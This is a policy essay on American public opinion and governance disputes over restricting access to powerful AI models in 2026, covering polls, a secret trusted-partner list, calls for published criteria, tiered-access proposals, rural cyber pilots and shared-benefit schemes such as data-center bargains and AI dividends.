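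Support for the controls is less clear among young adults. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. They were also the least worried age group, with 41 percent more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over. An advocate of the resentment view could fairly point to these young adults, who will be voting for another fifty years.

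Other pollsters found the opposite. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74 percent of adults under 30 thought the government had done too little, the highest share of any age group. Ortutay and Sanders reported that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI had cooled and young adults had become more skeptical on several measures.

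The institute's result is probably an outlier. Each of its age groups had only 200 to 400 people, so the margin of error for each group is at least five to seven points. Pew Research Center warned in 2024 that opt-in polls are especially unreliable for young adults, because some respondents claim to be young and click through the questions carelessly. Careless answers push any result toward an even split. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, which only partly fixes the problem.

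### Testing a model and reserving it

Voters can want AI tested before release without accepting the access controls, though supporters of the view often infer the second from the first. A voter who wants the government to test a model first may still object when Apple and JPMorganChase get it while everyone else waits, or may think that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for a bank.

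The poll questions match some restrictions more closely than others. The table pairs each kind of restriction with the closest question a pollster has asked, and includes one result from June 2024 that TIME reported. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the 2026 questions.

| Restriction | Pollster | Choice or proposal | Result | Missing from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
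| Delay before public release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review | 65% required, 22% voluntary | Whether chosen companies may use the model in the meantime |
| Abilities kept for vetted users | AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | Prevent release of tools that terrorists or adversaries could use, or move as fast as possible | 75% of each party chose prevention | Whether anyone should get the tools |
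| Limits by nationality | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Restrict sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% support, 16% oppose | Citizens of friendly countries, whom the June directive also covered |
| Government approval | Verasight, June 2026 | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% support | Whether officials may choose who uses a model |

No national poll appears to have asked Americans whether a company or the government should reserve a powerful model for chosen firms. That question is central to the dispute about trusted partners, so the gap is serious.

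In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, a policy research organization, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above." Most of the people who chose an option chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.

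A public-private partnership resembles the trusted-partner system, so this result might indicate support for that system too. But acceptance rose with income. After adjusting for age, sex and views on AI, people in households earning $100,000 or more had almost three times the odds of picking a public-private partnership over "none of the above," compared with people in households earning under $25,000. If that pattern holds for trusted partners, the system would be most acceptable to the people most likely to work for one. The survey also predates Mythos by a year, and respondents were not told that an organization allowed to "operate" AI might have access that they could not get.

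In one question, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between security and public benefit. Seventy-one percent prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent prioritized giving developers "the freedom to innovate and bring benefits of AI to the public." But the question framed security as limiting developers and keeping out foreign enemies, so a respondent could choose it without imagining that their own employer might also be denied access.

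Pollsters could easily write a better question. They could describe a model that finds flaws in software, explain that its maker will give it to banks and technology companies three months before anyone else, and ask whether people approve. Half the sample could read that the company chose the partners, and the other half that the White House did. The difference between the two halves would show how much approval depends on who chooses, which would be more useful than another poll showing that Americans favor safety.

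### How far the numbers can bend

These results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked people about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI. The ban won by 63 percent to 17 when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66 percent to 21 when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centers also fell when the institute offered regulated data centers as the alternative. An advocate for a ban could quote the first result truthfully without mentioning the second.

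The institute's most lopsided results came from agree-or-disagree questions. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, particularly when they have not thought about the issue before. One statement said both that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should deal with it, so people who agreed with only one part could not answer accurately.

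A survey question can also be out of date by the time it is asked. In June, the institute told respondents that White House officials were "considering" an executive order on formal safety review. Eight days earlier, Trump had signed Order 14409, which kept review voluntary.

None of the major poll questions tied safety to a personal sacrifice. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favor of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and Gallup's wording was similar. Slower development would burden someone else, and many respondents want it anyway. Nobody asked whether they would accept safety rules that gave a competitor access to a better model than they could use.

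People also seem to know little about AI. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48 percent on average, about what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. Disputes over access are even less well known. In February, during Anthropic's public fight with the Department of War, 56 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about it, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank.

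People don't need to understand a technology to have a sensible view about it, and voters who know nothing about aircraft engines are right to want them inspected. Low knowledge still matters because opinions based on little knowledge can shift when a party leader takes a side. Verasight tested this in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) with a proposal to put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund. Fifty-nine percent of Republicans supported it when they saw no sponsor, and 48 percent when they read that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders.

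Rutgers found a larger partisan reversal on trust. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44 and 56 percent. But 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation in the summer survey, so support for regulation seems to be more stable than trust in AI.

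People can want rules and still expect little of those who would write them. In May, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 4 in 10 trust neither party on AI. Support for a power to block models may not last if a few decisions look like favors.

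### What the anger is about

Rutgers found that the share of adults who say AI makes them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in the summer of 2026. The researchers surveyed 5,154 people online between July 5 and August 1. Like the AI Policy Institute, they did not draw a random sample. But they used a similar method both times, so the rise is more reliable than either figure alone.

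An increase of that size in under two years fits the resentment view, but it would also fit anger about lost jobs, data centers or chatbots in schools, and Rutgers did not publish the reasons. The closest evidence on what unhappy people want comes from Annenberg's first survey. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 83 percent of respondents who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect.

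So pessimists mostly want more regulation, but they may still dislike particular controls, most likely those that companies run. Seventy-four percent of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In June, 52 percent of voters told Fox News that Big Tech was a greater threat to the country than big government, a reversal from 2019 (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). Glasswing, a program in which Anthropic picks Google, Microsoft and Apple as its partners, gives such voters little reassurance. They could consistently support a government review and distrust Glasswing.

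### The midterms

Public support for required review had not led to a requirement by the fall. On September 29 Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves voluntarily, including through third-party safety assessments. Meanwhile, many candidates from both parties were running against AI expansion, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

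Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. The article also judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, although Trump would still have to sign it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

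Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which weakens any claim that voters rewarded support for safety. Campaign groups choose whom to back, so in a wave election a group that favors the winning side's candidates will have a good record whatever voters think of its cause. The results do suggest that industry money could not make caution about AI a losing position, which should largely reassure nervous legislators.

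Candidates campaigned on job losses, utility bills they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues concerns who may use Mythos. A new member of Congress who won on them has a mandate to be tough on AI companies, and could act on it by tightening access, forcing developers to justify their partner lists, or leaving access alone and trying to lower electricity prices.

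### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

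Four of these companies were already defendants in the subscribers' suit, which accuses them of conspiring to go too slowly. The nonprofits want a court to stop them. Their case is useful for the argument about resentment as an example of people who are angry at AI companies demanding more restriction.

It measures public opinion no better than the subscribers' suit does. A complete halt is also a minority position. When Quinnipiac gave adults four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A ban on building new models would not by itself open or close access to existing ones, so Mythos 5 could stay with its approved users.

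## The view that the fault lies in how approved users are chosen

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the rules for reviewing frontier models. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which promotes right-to-compute laws, to Public Citizen, which sued two months later to stop the development of stronger models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public and warned that a confidential process would erode public trust.

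People who hold this view accept that some users may have to get a dangerous model before others, but they object to officials choosing those users in secret. They think the controls could keep public support if outsiders could see the rules and challenge the decisions. These changes would improve the procedure without necessarily widening access.

### A list that outsiders cannot check

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some customers. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" named in an annex could have the model. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. There were more than 100, but *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which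 ones. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by then, so some were presumably left out, perhaps because they were foreign. "No one knows how these companies are picked," John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told reporters, according to Hiru News.

In July the dispute spread from one model to all models. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, described a new program called Gold Eagle, under which a central government body would decide which partners could join a model's launch.

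Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that Order 14409 never defines "trusted partner." It also noted that within a day of the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with the relevant agencies. The problem is that this advice is sound, because when there are no criteria to meet, a company improves its chances by getting to know the officials.

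Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, imagined officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, leaving out the Democratic National Committee, and telling nobody. He also imagined a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. He accepted that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. In October, he still considered it an open question which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

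The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar argument from the right. In June, its analyst Juan Londoño called the order "a step in the right direction" but warned about the government's discretion in choosing partners, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Six weeks later, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that the process might be worse than formal licensing, which Cato also opposes. The Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, at least must decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, got Fable 5 back through private talks about a flaw another company had reported, and the government published no expert evaluation. Londoño feared "subjective cronyism" and punishment of companies that officials dislike.

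Neither Conner nor Londoño names an organization that got its place as a favor, but the list is secret, so this is only weak evidence that none did. Their claim about punishment has more support. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and trying to designate it a supply chain risk, months before the Commerce Department acted against the company. But the June directive could have come from officials retaliating against Anthropic or from officials worried about hackers, and outsiders had no way to tell which.

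### How one favor taints the rest

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials hand out places on the approved list as favors. Suppose 10 percent of approvals look suspicious under an honest process (a place goes to a donor's firm, say) and 50 percent do under a corrupt one. After hearing of one suspicious approval, the voter should put the chance of corruption at about 56 percent, and after a second, at about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but most plausible choices also give a large jump. The voter now doubts every place on the list, including those that went to power companies for good reasons.

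With published criteria, anyone can check whether the donor's firm qualified. If it did, the case stops looking suspicious. If it didn't, officials broke a rule, and people can demand that officials follow it without wanting it abolished.

Just publishing the names would also help. In the same example, a voter who could see ten approvals, only one of them odd, would put the chance of corruption below 1 percent. If the list is secret, the public hears mostly about scandals, because journalists report the odd case and ignore the nine ordinary ones.

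RUSI argued more broadly that once officials treat access as a matter of national security, a small circle decides who may use these models, without the debate and disclosure of ordinary politics. It accepted that tiers can be reasonable but objected that nobody outside can see the criteria. It contrasted the order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model, but under published articles of a law. If nobody has defended a control in public, it will probably have few defenders when a scandal comes.

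### Five questions for the framework

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, wrote *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* on August 5, the day after Forlini (2026) reported that the framework would stay private. De Mooy (2026) concedes that security review before release is reasonable, but asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the process.

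| Question | What outsiders knew in August 2026 | De Mooy's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | Publish the abilities that trigger review, the standard of evidence and the steps of the decision, but keep the tests classified |
| How long can review last? | "Up to thirty days," with no rule on when the clock starts or what happens when it stops | A fixed maximum, then release by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons |
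| Who gets access? | About 100 organizations had it, with no published criteria | Publish the criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | No known route | A written explanation, a stated path out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to report, and officials had reportedly told the government's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

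She cites export control as a precedent for publishing the threshold. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger its rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

The comparison is inexact because a specification sheet can't show what a model is able to do. Ferren and Nguyen noted in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model that seems unremarkable in testing may become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. De Mooy wants developers to know before training ends whether they face review, and about the only thing they can know that early is how much computation they are using. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ calculations. She calls such a number a screen, not a definition of risk, since a developer can stay just under it or add abilities later with cheap further training.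 She would pair any threshold with tests for dangerous abilities. The screen would still tell developers whether to expect a review, which answers the complaint about arbitrary treatment even if it misses some dangerous models.

Release by default would need a separate time limit for the partner stage. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warned companies that the public can wait longer than the order's 30 days. A default that applied only to that period could open a model to 100 organizations and leave everyone else waiting indefinitely. Release by default could also let a dangerous model through, because the government has cut its cybersecurity workforce and overworked testers could run out of time. Under De Mooy's rule, they could still block the model, but they would have to name the law they were using and explain why.

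De Mooy also wanted penalties when reviewers failed to report. The reviewers would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and after repeated failures the arrangement would lapse or go back to Congress for renewal. Without such penalties, a secretive administration could publish good rules and then ignore them.

### A hospital that wants to be on the list

A regional hospital with a security team of four might depend on old software for its laboratory and drug pumps. It would want early access to the next withheld model to find flaws before attackers do.

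Under the present process, the hospital first has to work out whom to ask. The security chief writes to two agencies and to the developer and hears nothing. Three months later, a hospital chain in the next state announces that it is a trusted partner. There may be an innocent explanation. Ferren and Nguyen pointed out that small operators often struggle to install the patches they already have, so a tool that finds more flaws might not help this hospital much. Its computers may also be too poorly guarded for a developer to trust it with a model that others want to steal. Or the chain's chief executive may have a friend in the White House. The hospital cannot tell which explanation is true, and the most useful thing its director can do is seek a favor too, by calling a member of Congress.

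Suppose that officials had published criteria, as De Mooy wants, and that one of them was the ability to install urgent patches within a week. The hospital takes a month. Officials give that reason in the refusal letter, so the director hires a contractor and applies again. The director could also appeal if officials extended to applicants the right of appeal that De Mooy proposed for developers. The hospital still has no model, and the chain's lawyers are still better at filling in forms. But the director's complaint is now about a one-week deadline, which officials can defend or change.

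A small security firm would be a harder case if intelligence officials suspected one of its engineers of working for a foreign government. De Mooy allows narrow redactions for national security, so the founder might receive a letter with the only important paragraph blacked out and know no more than the hospital does today. Here the appeal matters more than the explanation, because an official with security clearance could read the evidence on the firm's behalf.

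Anthropic's application tiers already have some of these features. They would probably satisfy the hospital for models already on sale, but they would not get the hospital onto the list for the next model.

### Answers from the order's defenders

Defenders of secrecy argue that developers could use published thresholds and test questions to tune a model to score just below the line, and that hackers could use a list of partners to look for organizations with unfixed flaws. These are good reasons to classify the tests and perhaps to hide some names. They don't justify hiding the criteria for partners, since an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that hospitals may apply. A White House official, quoted on Alex Goryachev's website, also said that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified, so at least some of the secrecy is a choice.

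The White House can also cite the order's clause denying any power to license models. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made vetting mandatory, so the clause reflects a real retreat. But it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "a license will no longer be required" for the organizations in the annex, so Anthropic still needed one for everybody else until the controls ended four days later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as, in practice, an involuntary licensing regime. The clause doesn't help the hospital either, because the developer volunteered and the hospital did not.

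The White House's denial that it approves releases is harder to judge. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," an official said, according to Quartz. That was plainly untrue of Anthropic in late June, when Lutnick decided who could have Mythos 5, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It may be true of later releases, since the CNBC sources who contradicted it were anonymous. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI choose the partners and should publish the criteria themselves. The administration could support its denial by releasing the framework, and the denial becomes less believable the longer it waits.

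The best answer is that the early restrictions were temporary. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model." The limited phases of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon each lasted about two weeks. An unfair list does little damage in two weeks, when the hospital would barely have had time to apply. But this answer applies only to individual models, not to the process. De Mooy feared that White House discretion would become the permanent way of governing these models, and the framework was still secret in October. The abilities that developers reserve for vetted users also have no public release date.

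### Whether the critics want fewer controls

So far the complaint about secrecy has led mostly to demands for legislation. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" and warned that inconsistent policy would drive customers to foreign models, including Chinese ones. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian-led body. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possible congressional override. Londoño also wants a statute, but only for significant risks. None of them asked for Mythos 5 to be open to everyone.

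Publishing the rules might well split this alliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable federal rules, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed the September letter, complained to Fortune of an "arbitrary and burdensome" regime. Once the rules are public, some signers will think them too weak and others too strict, and both groups will have specific wording to criticize.

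Ordinary voters also show little sign of sharing the complaint. Most people in Verasight's June poll knew too little about the disputed model to take a side. The people who object to secret selection are mostly lawyers, policy analysts and legislators. They are few, but some of them would write any law Congress passes, and a statute would be much harder to undo than Order 14409.

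## The view that wider tiers and shared benefits can keep support

A hospital that is fairly refused access to a model still has to do without it. Some people think controls will last only if those they exclude get something in return and can see that they do.

People without access to the restricted model already benefit, because anyone who installed fixes for the flaws that Project Glasswing's members found is safer. But prevented break-ins don't make the news, so this benefit wins few supporters.

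Political scientists call it policy feedback when a program creates its own defenders. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell argued that Social Security had helped make older Americans one of the country's most politically active groups, partly because they had a monthly check to protect. Retirees would lose that check if Congress repealed the program. A benefit can protect access controls in the same way only if it would end when they do. A hospital that gets free security software would keep it even if everyone could use Mythos, so the software gives the hospital no reason to defend the restriction.

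Some proposals would let more people use restricted models. Others would pay the places that host data centers, or the public as a whole. Most of these proposals address other problems, such as hacking or stalled construction, so it is largely an inference that they would help access controls last.

### Matching models to defenders

Differential access is a strategy for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers have. A developer chooses among three approaches according to how dangerous the model is:

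- Promote Access is for lower-risk models. The developer opens them to everyone, and may offer defenders money or technical help to start using them.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk models. The developer checks who users are, monitors them and unlocks more abilities for those it has vetted.
- Deny by Default is for models that could give a small criminal group the hacking skills of a state. Only a few defenders get them.

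The developer can place a model by scoring its skill in each area of cybersecurity from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-funded state) and using the highest score. A model with a trainee's skill at most tasks and a state's skill at one counts as state-level.

The developer then considers the user's maturity, meaning how well an organization protects its own systems and whether its staff could put the model to use, and its criticality, meaning how much other people depend on it. Microsoft rates highly on both, so it gets access early. A hospital or power company is critical but often immature. Independent security researchers may be very skilled, but few people depend on any one of them, so they would probably be among the first to lose access when models became more dangerous.

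Users have to be more mature to get access to more capable models. This requirement would shut the hospital out of the models it has most reason to fear. Supporters of differential access would instead give those models to the companies that make or guard the hospital's systems. For the most dangerous models, a government could run the model itself, test the hospital's network on request, and send the hospital a list of weaknesses without giving it access to the model.

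The hospital might not lose much by this. Attackers often get in through careless setup. In 2021, hackers forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, after getting in through a remote login that asked only for a password. Finding a login like that doesn't require a special model, though hidden software flaws may matter more as AI makes them easier to find. But help that arrives through a supplier looks like an ordinary software update, so patients and staff would not know that a restricted model had helped them.

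### Tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems instead of users. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, is open to researchers, developers and businesses, who have to register and identify themselves for the more capable models. Tier 3 contains systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organizations can use them, for approved purposes, and the operator logs how the organizations use them.

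Four things determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its intended use together with its safety record. Each suggests a tier, and the highest one wins:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to schools. Its purpose suggests Tier 1, but if it can also work for hours on its own with control over students' online accounts, its autonomy pushes it toward Tier 3, whatever the company calls it.

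Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, because nobody checks developers who assign their own. They also propose a ceiling on how widely a developer may share a system. The ceiling falls as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. Their formula allows the widest access that keeps expected risk within a limit chosen by regulators. They don't specify how to calculate that risk, so regulators would still have to decide how much access to allow.

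Applied literally, this scheme would narrow public access. Anyone can pay for a frontier model such as Fable 5 today, but the scheme would put a system with advanced coding and planning abilities in Tier 3, which is for vetted organizations. Millions of subscribers would lose something they already use, and Brehm's theory predicts the strongest reaction to that kind of loss. Regulators could avoid this by treating a model with strong safeguards as a separate, less capable system in a lower tier. The result would be close to what Anthropic already does with Fable and Mythos.

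Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier access concentrates ability among fewer people. They expect a broad Tier 2, and some Tier 3 access for vetted researchers and auditors, to reduce this concentration but not eliminate it.

### What rural hospitals have received

The nearest thing to an official promise of wider access is the clause in Order 14409 on getting security tools, and perhaps covered models, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Federal Register text gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days, until July 2, to issue directives and guidance on it through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order provided no money and made everything in it depend on what Congress had funded.

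CISA was in poor shape for the job. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts and in October set out a yearlong review of its services. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that public discussion of the White House's AI task force had also left CISA out. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

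The visible help has come from a different office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. On August 31 it launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot for water utilities in Texas. The pilot includes free AI tools, staged attacks to find weaknesses, and advice from private companies (Abdullahi 2026, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*). The results will inform a possible expansion to utilities across the country (Sabin 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*).

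On October 26 the office began a similar program, Project Lifeline 250, for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Companies are to defend hospital networks, replace risky old devices and supply backup equipment so that hospitals can keep treating critical patients after an attack. One recipient is a hospital in Newberry, according to Greenville Business Magazine's *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026). Muoio's *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot also lets officials evaluate the tools for use nationwide.

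This help is useful, but it isn't access to a frontier model. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes the services and the participating companies but mentions no such model. Microsoft, one of those companies, was also a Glasswing launch partner, so a hospital might benefit from Mythos indirectly, much as supporters of differential access would want. Texas utilities are getting AI tools that may or may not run on a restricted model. Neither pilot covers community banks, which the order also names.

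Hospitals also have to take up the offer. An earlier free cybersecurity program, announced in June 2024, had reached about 350 of some 1,800 small and rural hospitals by that September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House’s free cyber* (2024). CyberExperts' *Rural Hospitals Strengthen Defenses with Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Lifeline* reported that by March 2025 Microsoft counted more than 550 in its part of the effort, nearly a third of the country's rural hospitals. That is decent growth, but most rural hospitals still weren't using the free help nine months after the launch.

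The pilots are a weak basis for lasting political support. Starks reported that the office had not said what would happen after the six months, and that it had publicly worked only with Republican-led states. The Texas pilot should end around the end of February 2027. If the help stops then, the utilities will have little benefit left to defend, and a Democratic governor whose state never got a pilot will have reason to complain about favoritism.

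### The Capacity Expansion Bargain

None of these programs chooses its beneficiaries because they live near a data center. The proposals about hosting data centers mostly concern money and electricity. *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms* (Drapeau, 2026) calls for a "Capacity Expansion Bargain" in which companies pay the costs their data centers create, add power to the grid, publish operating data and strengthen nearby communities. In return, governments would keep to agreed tax and permit terms and decide on qualifying projects by a deadline.

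Most of the detail is about electricity. Each data center would have its own contract with the utility, including

- a minimum payment for the capacity it reserves,
- the cost of new substations and grid connections,
- a fee if the company walks away, and
- enough new power supply in the region to meet its demand.

Drapeau also wants a plain-English fact sheet before approval, covering water and electricity use, public subsidies, permanent jobs, and contributions to roads, emergency services and worker training. Independent experts would check the operating data once the site opened. Companies that made false claims would pay penalties and return their subsidies.

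Data from the utility AEP Ohio provide some evidence that such contracts work. The company says developers first requested more than 30,000 megawatts, nearly three times its system's peak demand. Under new rules with escalating financial commitments, requests fell to about 13,000 megawatts by the time developers had to pay for a study, and to 5,642 megawatts in signed contracts. The rules discouraged speculative projects, but these figures don't show whether people living nearby became happier about the remaining ones.

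Drapeau argues that the bargain could survive a change of party, because Republicans could defend it as protecting people who pay electricity bills and Democrats as holding companies to account. But this argument is about support for data centers, and the bargain does not cover who may use the models that run inside them. A resident who got everything Drapeau proposes would have a lower risk of rising bills, and perhaps a better road, but no new way to access Mythos and no reason to care whether the government kept its access controls.

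### Trading sites for access

In *Cut Off*, Leicht links hosting with access at the level of countries. US allies would offer American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for data centers, and in return the companies would sign contracts promising to always provide frontier models. Leicht expects approved access to favor companies that can afford "the lawyers and lobbyists," and wants allies to have some leverage.

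The host country would enforce the deal by controlling the power supply. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut the power and leave the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. If Washington ordered a company to cut off access to its models, it would anger American companies that had invested heavily abroad.

The June shutdown is a good test of this idea. No contract with an ally would have allowed Anthropic to refuse the Commerce Department's order. The ally could have retaliated by switching off the data center, but that would have punished Anthropic for obeying the law and cost the ally tax revenue. Few governments would do that over a nineteen-day interruption, though the threat would be more believable against a ban that lasted years. Leicht accepts that hosts would have to compensate investors for the risk. The host country's taxpayers or energy customers would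 bear that cost.

An American town would have much less leverage. It may control zoning and some tax breaks, but it usually doesn't control the power plant. The company that owns the data center may rent it to an AI developer that has no contract with the town. Once the data center is built, the town has given away most of what it had to trade. The federal government may also influence who counts as a trusted partner.

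None of these proposals gives a community access in return for hosting a site. A county could still get something close to that by requiring the developer, as a condition of approving a site, to test the security of the county's hospital, water system and schools once a year with the strongest model available, and to pay for repairs. Nobody in the county would need an account, so the developer would take on little extra risk. The restriction would also make the test more useful, because few others could run one. But for residents to notice the benefit, county officials would have to publish at least some of the results without revealing unfixed problems to hackers.

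### Computing time, shares and dividends

Governments can also share the computers that AI needs. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give American researchers computing time, data and models. New York has funded Empire AI, a computing center that universities in the state share, and California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute.

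These public computing programs help a university laboratory study open-weight models or train small ones. They can't supply Mythos, because Anthropic keeps the parameters, so even a laboratory with unlimited public computing would need Anthropic's permission to use the model. Public computing therefore makes exclusion less painful for researchers but gives them no reason to support it.

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute," in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. This is the most direct offer to people who feel left behind by price, and it would answer the complaint about a "permanent underclass" better than any vetting reform. But it would be hard to combine with access controls. If people could sell their shares, someone the developer had refused could buy capacity from strangers. To prevent this, the developer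 would have to check every sale or limit everyone's share to the safest version of the model.

Public ownership would give people money instead. Under the Sanders proposal that Verasight polled, a public fund would hold half of AI companies' stock. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and private land at the same rate. The taxes would go into a fund that pays every adult citizen annually.

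Alaska has shown how durable such a payment can be. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999, more than 80 percent of voters said no when asked whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

A national AI dividend would be smaller for each person, because far more people would share it. A fund that held $1 trillion in AI stock and paid out 4 percent a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $118 a year. People might appreciate the money, but it wouldn't make up for losing a job or a client to a competitor with a better model.

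The dividend could also build support for the AI industry while weakening support for restrictions on access, because shareholders earn more when a company sells more. A citizen with a stake in Anthropic would gain financially if the company released Mythos to everyone, at least until something went badly wrong.

### Four people in one county

The table shows what four users in a hypothetical county with a new data center would gain under the different schemes: a small public hospital, a twelve-person company that sells software to dentists, a university laboratory that looks for flaws in medical devices, and a retired bus driver who uses a chatbot to write letters. The first row assumes a model as strong at hacking as Mythos.

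| Scheme | Hospital | Software company | Laboratory | Retired driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access | Tests and fixes through suppliers | Probably no access | Perhaps supervised access for a few people | Safer software |
| Toh and Jain's tiers | Tier 2 after registering; Tier 3 if vetted | Tier 2 after registering | Tier 2; Tier 3 for vetted research | Tier 1 and perhaps some of Tier 2 |
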